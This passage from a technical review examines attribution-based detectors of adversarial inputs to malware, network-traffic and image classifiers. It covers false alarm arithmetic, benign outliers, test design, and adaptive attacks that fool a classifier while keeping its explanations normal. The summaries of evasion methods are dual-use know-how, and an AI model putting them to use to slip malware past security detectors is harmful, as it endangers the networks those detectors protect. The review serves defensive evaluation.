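| A | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.9 | +0.05 | −0.45 |

The two classifiers would make the same decision on every real flow in the example, but they produce very different signatures. Retraining a base classifier could also change its signatures greatly without changing its decisions, and a second-stage detector might then raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

The problem also affects LOO on EMBER features, because setting a single non-zero entry of the byte histogram to zero produces a vector that no file can have.

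It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not count how many queries broke the rules. When they switched to versions of SHAP designed around valid traffic, the correlation between attributions and changes in the score stayed almost the same for the neural network and the random forest, but rose from 0.58 to 0.71 for boosted trees. The average time per explanation for boosted trees also rose, from 0.10 ms to almost two seconds, which is far too slow to check every flow.

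## How often would benign outliers be flagged?

The base classifier labels a successful evasive input benign, so a second-stage detector has to separate it from every other input with that label, most of which are legitimate. These include benign outliers, such as a specialist program with a few hundred users, a new version of a common program built with a different compiler, or a hospital device that uses an old protocol. Like the SMS backup app described earlier, these outliers can have explanations as conflicted as those of disguised malware, although nobody manipulated them.

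The benign label also covers ordinary attacks that the base classifier missed. In Maseno and colleagues' clean test, about 3% of the windows that each model labelled normal were attacks. An operator would want the second stage to flag these, but flagging them counts as a false alarm because nobody had modified them. A test should report them separately from legitimate traffic.

A malware study can reasonably leave out benign files that the base classifier wrongly labels malicious, because the operator has already blocked them or sent them to an analyst, so the second stage never has to judge them. Image studies need to include such errors, since a clean photograph of a cat that the classifier labels a dog still reaches the detector.

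### What the clean sets held

A false alarm rate describes only the inputs in the test's clean set. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) add random noise to an input and measure how much the classifier's scores and its integrated-gradients attributions change. They set a limit on each change using inputs that had not been adversarially perturbed. On CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network traffic, their detector's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for five adversarial attacks. However, they call any input without an adversarial perturbation "benign", so their clean flows may include malicious traffic.

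| Detector | What the clean set held | Inputs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | images that the classifier labelled correctly | 1,000 | set to 1%, 5% or 10% |
| Fidel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 images, probably all labelled correctly | 9,339 | set to 5% |
| Sharma and colleagues | probably unperturbed attack flows | 10,000 | 0.45% |
| Güvenç Paltun and colleagues | normal mobile traffic from unspecified devices | probably 144 | about 9.7% |
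| Maseno and colleagues, GRU | perturbed windows whose predicted class stayed the same | about 1,055 | 13.9% |
| Maseno and colleagues, LSTM | perturbed windows whose predicted class stayed the same | about 1,262 | 15.5% |
| Bhusal and colleagues | correctly classified flows, in unknown proportions | 1,000 per run | not given for traffic |
| Grosse and colleagues, raw features | a random tenth of the Drebin apps | about 12,900 | at most about 2.5% |

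None of these studies reports a separate rate for rare benign inputs. The two lowest rates for security data also have obvious problems. The 0.45% probably describes attacks, and the 2.5% comes from a random split, which puts apps of the same age and kind in both the training and test data.

The 9.7% corresponds to the 14 false alarms inferred earlier, among 144 normal inputs. With so few inputs, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 16%. The same calculation gives 17 false alarms for LIME (11.8%) and 12 for permutation importance (8.3%). SHAP had better recall, but not clearly fewer false alarms.

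### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Let π be the share of evasive inputs among those that the base classifier labels benign, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. The precision of the second stage is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is evasive. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are evasive and 99,900 are not. The table applies the published rates to these numbers, using the lowest detection rate for the SHAP autoencoder and the GRU results for the drift detector.

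| Detector | Evasive inputs found | False alarms | Precision | Flags per evasive input found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP autoencoder (Sharma and colleagues) | 99 | 0.45% × 99,900 = 450 | 99 / 549 = 18% | 5.5 |
| SHAP ranges (Güvenç Paltun and colleagues) | 100 | 9.7% × 99,900 ≈ 9,710 | 100 / 9,810 = 1% | 98 |
| Explanation drift (Maseno and colleagues) | 71 | 13.9% × 99,900 ≈ 13,920 | 71 / 13,990 = 0.5% | 197 |

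That one input in 1,000 is evasive is only an assumption. If the rate were one in 10,000, the SHAP autoencoder's precision would fall from 18% to about 2%. The 18% also assumes that the detector flags legitimate flows as rarely as it flagged the clean set. If that set held only attacks, the real precision could be much lower.

By the same formula, an operator who wants half of all flags to be correct needs a false alarm rate a of πd / (1 − π). With 90% detection and one evasive input in 1,000, that rate is 0.09%. As a rough rule, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of inputs that are evasive.

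### How many false alarms an operator can accept

*Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) proposes a similar limit in a standard for malware tests. It recommends measuring detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or less, and gives one alert per 1,000 benign files as an example of an acceptable rate. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from a checklist rather than a measurement of how many false alarms analysts tolerate.

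The base classifier alone may reach that limit on false alarms. At its stricter threshold, Anderson and Roth's model wrongly flagged just under 0.1% of benign files. Adding a second stage with a false alarm rate of 0.45% would bring the total to about 0.55%, more than five times the model's own rate. If the second stage's rate were 1%, the rate at which many of the image studies report results, the total would be about eleven times the model's own rate.

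A false alarm percentage can be misleading for network traffic because the volumes are so large. A network with 10,000 flows per second carries 864 million a day. If nearly all of them are legitimate, a false alarm rate of 0.45% means 3.9 million alerts a day, and 0.1% means 864,000. A team that could examine 100 alerts a day would need a rate of about one in 8.6 million flows. Grouping alerts by device would help, since a single unusual device may produce thousands of flagged flows, but the test would then have to count devices as well as flows.

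As with ML-LOO, a good AUC is weak evidence of good detection at such low false-alarm rates. In Bhusal and colleagues' image tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, an AUC of 0.87 against weak FGSM attacks corresponded to 22.6% detection at 1% false alarms. Against attacks twice as strong, the AUC was 0.97 and the detection rate was 64.9%. The AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on traffic are therefore compatible with many missed attacks at 1% false alarms, and they give almost no information about detection at 0.1%.

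### One threshold per feature

When a detector checks each attribution against its own range, as in the rule that Güvenç Paltun and colleagues describe, every feature adds another chance of a false alarm. With m independent features, each outside its range with probability p, the share of clean inputs flagged is

1 − (1 − p)^m

For a normal distribution, p is 4.55% at two standard deviations, which gives the 21% and 84% mentioned earlier. The table adds a wider range and the EMBER features, and shows how wide the range must be to reduce the overall rate to 0.1%.

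| Features | Flagged at 2 standard deviations | Flagged at 3 | Standard deviations needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mobile network) | 21% | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| 39 (CIC-IoT2023) | 84% | 10% | 4.2 |
| 2,381 (EMBER) | nearly 100% | 99.8% | 5.1 |

The last column depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Under that assumption, fewer than one value in a million lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. Without it, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 1/5², or 4%. Attributions for rare features are often zero for almost every input and large for a few, so their share can be much closer to 4% than to one in a million.

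A better method is to record the largest deviation of any feature for each clean input, and set a single threshold at the 99.9th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for correlation between features and for the real shape of the distributions. But it requires several thousand clean inputs, and it controls the false alarm rate only for inputs like them. A benign outlier is flagged if even one attribution deviates beyond the threshold, and more features mean more chances for that to happen.

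Combining even two limits can cause confusion. Bhusal and colleagues say in one passage that they reject an input if either of its two changes is outside its limit, but in another that they accept it if either change is within its limit. If each limit alone flags 1% of clean inputs, the first rule flags between 1% and 2% and the second flags at most 1%. A factor of two matters when the target is one alert per 1,000 files.

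They also point out that a threshold set on validation data is unlikely to give exactly the same false alarm rate on test data, so they measure the rate again on the test data. But their validation and test images come from the same datasets, and an operator's new data would usually differ more from the validation data.

### Attributions of unfamiliar inputs

No attribution-based detector seems to have a published false alarm rate for benign outliers in malware or network traffic detection. The closest evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the classifier's training data. *GAIA* (2023) uses abnormal attribution gradients to detect these images, although nobody had manipulated them.

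The method has two versions. One measures the share of nonzero gradients in the network's internal feature maps, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. The other averages the gradients in each channel of those maps and looks for extreme averages. The table shows how many unfamiliar images each version flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of familiar ones. The CIFAR rows use the first version with a ResNet classifier, and the ImageNet rows use the second.

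| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of five collections | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, small photographs of many kinds of object | 36% |
| CIFAR-100 | average of five collections | 71% |
| ImageNet | plants and animals | 71% |
| ImageNet | places | 51% |
| ImageNet | average of four collections | 63% |

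The method was therefore about 7 to 19 times as likely to flag an unmanipulated image if the image was unfamiliar. The rate varied with the kind of unfamiliar image. On CIFAR-100, the method flagged house numbers more than twice as often as TinyImageNet photographs, which look more like the training images. By analogy, a detector might flag a program written in an uncommon language much more often than a new version of a familiar program.

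These percentages can't serve as estimates for malware detectors, but they do show that attributions can become abnormal without an attack. *GAIA* was designed to find outliers, whereas a detector trained on attacks might learn to ignore them. *GAIA*'s unfamiliar images also belong to none of the classifier's classes, while a rare accounting program still belongs to the benign class.

The abnormality also resembles that reported for attacks. Bhusal and colleagues observed that positive attributions spread over more pixels in adversarial images than in clean ones, and Yang and colleagues used greater dispersion to detect attacks. In *GAIA*, the unfamiliar images likewise have non-zero gradients in more places. A detector that measures only how widely attributions spread would have trouble telling unfamiliar images from adversarial ones.

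Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use one gradient-based method to detect both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. They compute the gradients with labels unlike any that the network saw in training, so their signal is not a feature attribution in the sense used here. They report better results than earlier methods on both tasks. Detecting both is useful to someone looking for any unusual input, but an operator who wants to block manipulated files and not rare ones needs some other way to tell the two apart.

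Whether an outlier looks manipulated may also depend on the dataset. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to MNIST images, the scores and attributions of attacked images changed more than those of clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 they changed less. Their detector therefore has to treat excessive sensitivity as suspicious on MNIST and excessive stability as suspicious on CIFAR-10. Those tests don't show whether rare software would appear too sensitive or too stable.

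The same problem occurs with raw features. Grosse and colleagues compared batches of MNIST digits with the training data using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is larger when two sets of data differ more. Mirroring the digits, a harmless change, raised the discrepancy from 0.105 for unmodified digits to 0.306, while the JSMA attack raised it only to 0.14.

Their retrained classifier wrongly put about 0.5% of clean MNIST digits in its outlier class. When they trained it on JSMA examples, it put in the outlier class a large share of the digits it would otherwise have confused with another digit. At least in this test, digits that were hard to classify were more likely to be falsely flagged.

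### Why an average can hide the outliers

If false alarms are concentrated among outliers, the overall rate depends on how many outliers the test contains. Let q be the share of outliers among benign inputs. The overall false alarm rate is

(1 − q) × (rate for ordinary inputs) + q × (rate for outliers)

Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 30% of outliers, and 2% of an operator's benign inputs are outliers. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.098% + 0.6%, or about 0.7%, and outliers cause 86% of the false alarms. A test without outliers would measure a rate of 0.1%, so the operator would see about seven times as many false alarms as expected, even though the detector had not changed.

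Such errors can also affect the same developers repeatedly. If a detector flags everything built with one uncommon compiler, the developers who use that compiler have a problem with every release, whereas flagging a random 0.1% of files would give each developer only an occasional problem. A single false alarm can also interrupt work on many computers, for example when a company installs a new version of a specialist program on 5,000 of them.

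The busy stadium mentioned earlier is a similar case on a mobile network. An ordinary recording may contain no such event, but a single event affects thousands of devices at once.

### A test that would measure the problem

The benign test data should be newer than all the data used to build the system, including the training data of both models, the background set for SHAP and the inputs used to set the threshold. EMBER2024 supports such a split, with 52 weeks of files for training and the next 12 for testing. Gradual change in benign software can also produce odd attributions, so the test should report the false alarm rate for each week.

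Later data will contain some outliers, but perhaps too few of each kind to measure how often the detector flags them. The researchers should therefore also hold out whole groups of benign inputs. For Windows files, a group could be all files from one publisher, compiler or packing tool. For traffic, it could be all traffic from one device model or protocol. The researchers should define the groups before looking at any attributions, because otherwise they could choose groups that the detector happens to handle well.

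This experiment has two useful versions. In one, the base classifier is trained on the group but the second stage is not, which isolates the second stage's errors. In the other, neither model is trained on the group, as happens with new software. The base classifier may then label some of the group's files malicious, and the researchers should count those files separately because they never reach the second stage. The results should include the flag rate for the worst group as well as the average.

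The groups don't have to be enormous. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent inputs, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 independent inputs with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. A group of 300 rare programs could only show that the rate is below 1%, but it would easily reveal a detector that flags 30% of them. Different builds of one program or overlapping windows of traffic should not count as independent inputs, because they are near-copies and add much less information than the same number of unrelated inputs.

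A further comparison would pair each evasive input with a benign one that has almost the same base classifier score. Many evasive inputs score just below the classifier's threshold, while most benign inputs score far lower. A detector could therefore do well in an ordinary test by flagging inputs that score close to the threshold, but it would also flag the benign inputs that score there. Matching the scores would test whether the detector can separate evasive from benign inputs in some other way.

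The researchers should set thresholds before the test, aiming for false alarm rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and report the detection rate and the actual false alarm rate at each. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which detects adversarial inputs from a graph of the network's internal processing instead of from attributions, reports the detection rate at 1% false alarms and the false alarm rate at 95% detection. In a few of its malware tests, it separated adversarial inputs from the rest almost perfectly, and the detection rate at 1% false alarms became unstable or uninformative. Publishing the individual scores would let readers check such cases. Near-perfect separation is also a reason to add harder benign files to the test.

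### Ranking inputs for review

A detector with too many false alarms to block files automatically could still help analysts decide what to examine first. Maseno and colleagues recommend using explanation drift to help prioritise suspicious inputs. Grosse and colleagues suggest that an expert could also learn from benign inputs in the outlier class, and could relabel them or remove them from the training data.

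The arithmetic partly supports this. If one input in 1,000 is evasive, an analyst picking inputs at random would examine about 1,000 to find each evasive one. Checking only flagged inputs would reduce that to 197 at the drift detector's published rates, or 98 at the mobile network detector's. This could be worthwhile if each check is an automatic run in an isolated test environment, but if each takes an analyst ten minutes, 197 checks would take almost 33 hours.

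However, these figures describe everything above the threshold, and analysts with limited time see only the top of the list. If they can examine one input in 1,000, the detector has to rank evasive inputs in the top 0.1%, so it again needs high detection at a very low false alarm rate. A detector trained only on clean data gives its highest scores to the inputs least like that data. Those may be strange but legitimate programs, with an evasive file that the attacker changed only slightly ranked below them. In the small drift test, too, some pairs labelled normal drifted more than most adversarial pairs.

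Reviewing can take less work over time. Once an analyst has cleared a rare program, the operator can add that exact file to a list of exceptions, so it needs only one check however many computers run it. This works less well for programs that update every week, and it rarely helps with network flows, which almost never repeat exactly. An exception for a whole device or protocol would cover more cases, but an attacker could use it to avoid detection.

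The ranking should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to lower the base classifier's threshold. In Anderson and Roth's test, the lower threshold caught about five percentage points more of the ordinary malware. It would probably also catch many evasive files that score just below the stricter threshold. An operator who has time to review another 0.9% of benign files could get this improvement without computing any attributions, so a second stage is worth adding only if it finds more attacks for the same number of reviews.

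## Does the signal survive an attacker who also shapes the explanation?

Nearly all the attacks used to test attribution-based detectors have aimed only to make the base classifier give a wrong label, with no attempt to keep the attributions ordinary. A more capable attacker would know about the detector and look for an input that fools the classifier and also produces attributions the detector accepts. If such inputs are easy to find, a detector that caught 99% of evasive inputs in a test could miss most of them once attackers learn how it works.

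### What the studies assumed about the attacker

Fidel and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had already defeated the best defences of the time, but they leave attacks customised to their own detector to future work. Maseno and colleagues list "fully adaptive explanation-aware adversaries" among the attacks they did not test.

Sharma and colleagues call their attacker "white-box" because it knows the intrusion detector's architecture and parameters. However, in all three of their attacks, the attacker tries only to change the detector's label, and their plans for future work do not mention an attacker who knows about the SHAP autoencoder. Wang and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows both the classifier and that something protects it, and they call an attacker who knows only the classifier "grey-box". By that definition, Sharma and colleagues tested only grey-box attacks.

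### Does SHAP lack a gradient?

Fidel and colleagues argue that a customised attack would be difficult because the calculation of SHAP values "is not differentiable". PGD follows the gradient of the classifier's score back to the pixels. If the calculation is not differentiable, an attacker could not do the same with the detector's score.

The Shapley formula does not support this claim. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the classifier's scores on versions of the input in which background values replace some of the features. With a fixed background set, that sum is differentiable wherever the classifier is. The signature that Fidel and colleagues use is simpler still, because there is only one layer between the output and the neurons they explain. If they explained the class scores before converting them to probabilities, each SHAP value is a shifted and rescaled activation, as the earlier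 formula shows. The activation has a gradient with respect to the image almost everywhere, so the SHAP value does too. The SHAP software may not return that gradient, but this is a limitation of the software.

The argument works better for decision trees, where TreeSHAP values change in jumps. But the trees' own scores also change in jumps, and attackers still evade trees. Amich and Eshete's guided attack reduced a random forest's accuracy on sandbox features to zero.

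*Deep Latent Defence* (2019) examines a similar obstacle in an image defence that includes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which provides no gradients. The defence still detected 96.54% of the attacked MNIST images when an attacker ran PGD against all of its models. The paper then considers a stronger attacker who replaces the missing gradient with an approximation. A missing gradient therefore makes an attack harder to build but does not rule it out.

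### Misleading the classifier and the explanation together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether an attacker could control both the label and the explanation. They attacked image classifiers, including a system for diagnosing skin cancer, paired with four kinds of explanation method. With full access to the classifier and the explanation method, they produced images that the classifier mislabelled but whose attribution maps looked much like those of the original images.

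They conjecture that this is possible because each explanation method describes only one aspect of the classifier's behaviour. A gradient, for example, describes how the classifier responds to tiny changes, while a masking method describes how it responds when part of the image is hidden. The attacker only has to make the classifier behave normally in the aspect the method measures.

To test this, they took images designed to preserve one method's map and explained them with the other methods. The table gives the average difference between the maps of the attacked and original images, so a lower number means the attacker preserved the map more closely. The class activation map comes from the last convolutional layer, and the trained explainer is a separate network that predicts the map directly.

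| Map the attack tried to preserve | Gradient | Class activation map | Masking | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Class activation map | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Masking | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Trained explainer | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| None (ordinary PGD) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The attacks preserved the map they targeted, but the other maps usually changed about as much as under ordinary PGD. However, attacks that preserved the class activation map also reduced the change in the trained explainer's map from 0.22 to 0.13.

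A trained second-stage detector may pick up differences in a map that looks normal to people. Still, the experiment removes the main reason to expect a detectable signature, which is that attacks leave the explanation unconstrained.

### A limit that protects less than it seems to

Zhang and colleagues also found a conflict between the attacker's two aims. For integrated gradients, they derive a limit on how little the explanation can change when the score changes. In terms of the attributions before and after the attack, it can be written as

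|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Σᵢ |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

The same limit applies to explanation drift with SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may be too loose to stop an attack, because the attack may require a smaller change than would look suspicious.

The limit keeps the evasive signature away only from that of the original malicious file, which a second-stage detector never sees. The evasive signature can still be close to those of benign files. If an evasive file and a benign one have the same score, their attributions add up to the same total, so the attacker's two aims no longer conflict.

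### Stable explanations of mislabelled firmware

There is some evidence from security data that verdicts and explanations are partly independent. In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues classified firmware files from their first 1,024 bytes. Their network computes eight internal concepts and a weight for each. The sum of the weighted concepts determines the verdict, and each concept's contribution to that sum forms part of the explanation.

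The PGD attack, which was not designed to preserve the explanation, changed each byte value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 99.38% to about 3%, but the explanations before and after the attack had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96.

However, the experiment does not show that evasive malware keeps its explanation. About 98% of the files were benign, so accuracy could fall to 3% only if the network labelled nearly all the benign files as malware, whereas evasion requires it to label malware as benign. The similarity of 0.96 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the explanations of two different clean files are. Georgiades and colleagues caution that the changed bytes may not form a working file, and that an adaptive attacker might manipulate the stability of explanations.

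### Malware has to keep working

One reply is that attackers have less freedom with malware and network traffic than with images. In a linear Drebin model, this can even produce a guarantee. Let P be the total of an app's positive contributions, N the total size of its negative ones, and b the bias. The model labels the app benign only if P − N + b < 0, so N must be greater than P + b. The total of the absolute attributions is then

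P + N > 2P + b

The example malware described earlier had P = 3.2 and b = −1.0. If the attacker can only add features, P cannot fall, so every version that passes as benign has a total above 5.4. A detector with a threshold of 5 would catch all of these versions, even if the attacker knew the threshold and every weight.

But by the same inequality, any legitimate app with positive contributions of 3.2 also has a total above 5.4, so the detector would flag it too. The guarantee is useful only if few legitimate apps contain that much suspicious evidence. It also fails if the attacker can hide features, and it does not cover malware with P below 3.0.

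In the other evidence for this reply, El-Mahmoud and colleagues' corrections stopped about a fifth of the successful attacks on traffic, and most of the modified Windows files that fooled MalConv did not newly evade the tree model. These results show that practical constraints make evasion harder, but neither experiment required the attacker to evade an attribution-based detector as well as the base classifier.

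### A second model to fool

An input that must pass two models has to satisfy more conditions than one that must pass only the first. The best evidence from security data comes from a detector that does not use attributions, Grosse and colleagues' Drebin classifier with an outlier class. An attacker who targeted it directly had to change more than twice as many features as before, but still succeeded.

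Wang and colleagues used images to test attacks on X-Ensemble's detector. They knew of no algorithm that could attack its random forest directly, so they attacked the individual networks that feed the forest and checked whether the resulting images also evaded the full detector.

The network that uses integrated gradients missed 98% of the images designed to evade it, while those that use plain gradients or guided backpropagation missed 63–69%. The full detector missed 26–45%, so combining the networks helped. Only 10–11% of the images it missed also fooled the classifier, so about 3–5% of all attacked images got past both.

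That last figure probably makes the system look safer than it is. The attacks appear to have targeted only the detector's networks, so there was little reason for the images to fool the classifier. The unprotected classifier mislabels 8% of clean Fashion-MNIST images and 14% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so 10–11% is close to its ordinary error rate. An attacker who targeted both the classifier and the detector could succeed much more often.

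### Several explanation methods at once

Attacks on one explanation method have limited effect on others, which suggests using several. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes an attack on an image that manipulated its guided backpropagation map, while the average of the maps from three other methods was more resistant. *ExAD* (Vardhan, 2021) also combines explanation methods to detect attacked images, and reports promising results in limiting the success of white-box attacks.

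Zhang and colleagues suggest the same approach but point out that different methods can give very different explanations of the same input, which makes them hard to combine, and that an attacker can target all of them at once. Attacking the average of several maps is harder than attacking one map, but we can't tell how much harder from an example in which the attacker targeted only one method.

*Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) examines this issue for a defence that combines image classifiers rather than explanation methods. The defence became less effective as the attacker learned more about which models it contained. The paper also considers choosing a new random team of models for each input, so that even an attacker who knows all the models can't tell which ones will be used. A malware detector could also choose explanation methods randomly for each input, but it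 would need a separate second-stage model for each method or combination.

All of this evidence comes from images. For malware and traffic, each extra method would also add computing time, and it would add false alarms if any method can raise an alert on its own.

### Explanations that follow the prediction

Another proposal is to make the explanation match the classifier's behavior more closely. Zhang and colleagues trained an explainer on images from their own attack. It then produced maps for attacked images that differed clearly from those of the originals, while the maps of clean images hardly changed. This is encouraging, but the comparison again requires the original image, which an operator would not have.

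A model can also produce its prediction and explanation in a single computation. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compares selected features of an input with typical patterns for each class. The similarities determine both the label and the explanation. The model's accuracy averaged 97.33% on five security datasets, including network intrusions and Windows malware families, and it always gives the same explanation for the same input. On the PDF dataset, it wrongly flagged 0.70% of the benign files, compared with 0.10% for an ordinary neural network. Shreekumar and colleagues measured how faithful, concise, repeatable and fast the explanations were, but those measurements do not show whether the method resists an attacker.

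Building the explanation into a model does not necessarily make the model more robust. In the firmware experiment, an ordinary network of about the same size kept 46% accuracy under the PGD attack that reduced the self-explaining network to 3%.

Closer alignment between explanation and prediction could also make a second-stage detector less effective. If the explanation follows the prediction exactly, a malicious file that matches the benign patterns gets a benign explanation. An analyst could see which patterns let the file through, but the explanation would no longer conflict with the verdict.

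### Changing the settings after an attack

Adjusting a detector in response to a successful attack can be misleading, as Ma and Ye (2025) show in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI strengthens the neurons that respond to recognisable features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags an image if the predicted identity changes.

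AmI's developers reported detecting 97% of the images from one attack that adds a visible patch, while Ma and Ye detected only 19% with the default settings. They could reproduce the published figures by changing one setting from its default of 60, but each type of attack needed its own value, from 8 for patches to 19 for one set of images with adversarial glasses.

They also revisited a claim by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that AmI does not resist the Carlini-Wagner attack. At the default setting, AmI missed three images that had fooled the classifier. At a setting of 5, it caught all three, which Ma and Ye describe as a 100% detection rate. Their full results show the cost:

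| Setting | Images that did not fool the classifier | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (default) | 4,251 | 10 (0.2%) |
| 5 | 5,385 | 4,948 (92%) |

At the new setting, AmI flagged nearly everything. Ma and Ye criticise the original evaluation for including only adversarial images, which made it impossible to measure false alarms. An operator must also choose one setting before knowing which attack will come, and an attacker can adapt to that choice.

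### What a detection rate means without such an attacker

An attacker who knows about the second stage can still use an ordinary attack, so their best attack is at least as effective as those in the published tests. If a detector catches 99% of FGSM attacks, it will catch at most 99% of the best attacks by someone who knows about the detector and can make changes of the same size. The real rate could be much lower.

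The published rate is still relevant to attackers who prepare their files against the base classifier, or a substitute for it, and never test them against the full system. But if a security product blocks every flagged file, an attacker can get past the second stage without understanding it, by trying many variants and keeping one that passes both models. Sending flagged files to an analyst instead of blocking them immediately would give the attacker less information, but the files might run in the meantime.

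A more informative test would give the attacker access to both models and require each altered input to remain a working file or a valid flow. With the false alarm rate on benign inputs fixed, it would measure how many altered inputs evade both models, and how much more the attacker had to change them than to evade the base classifier alone.
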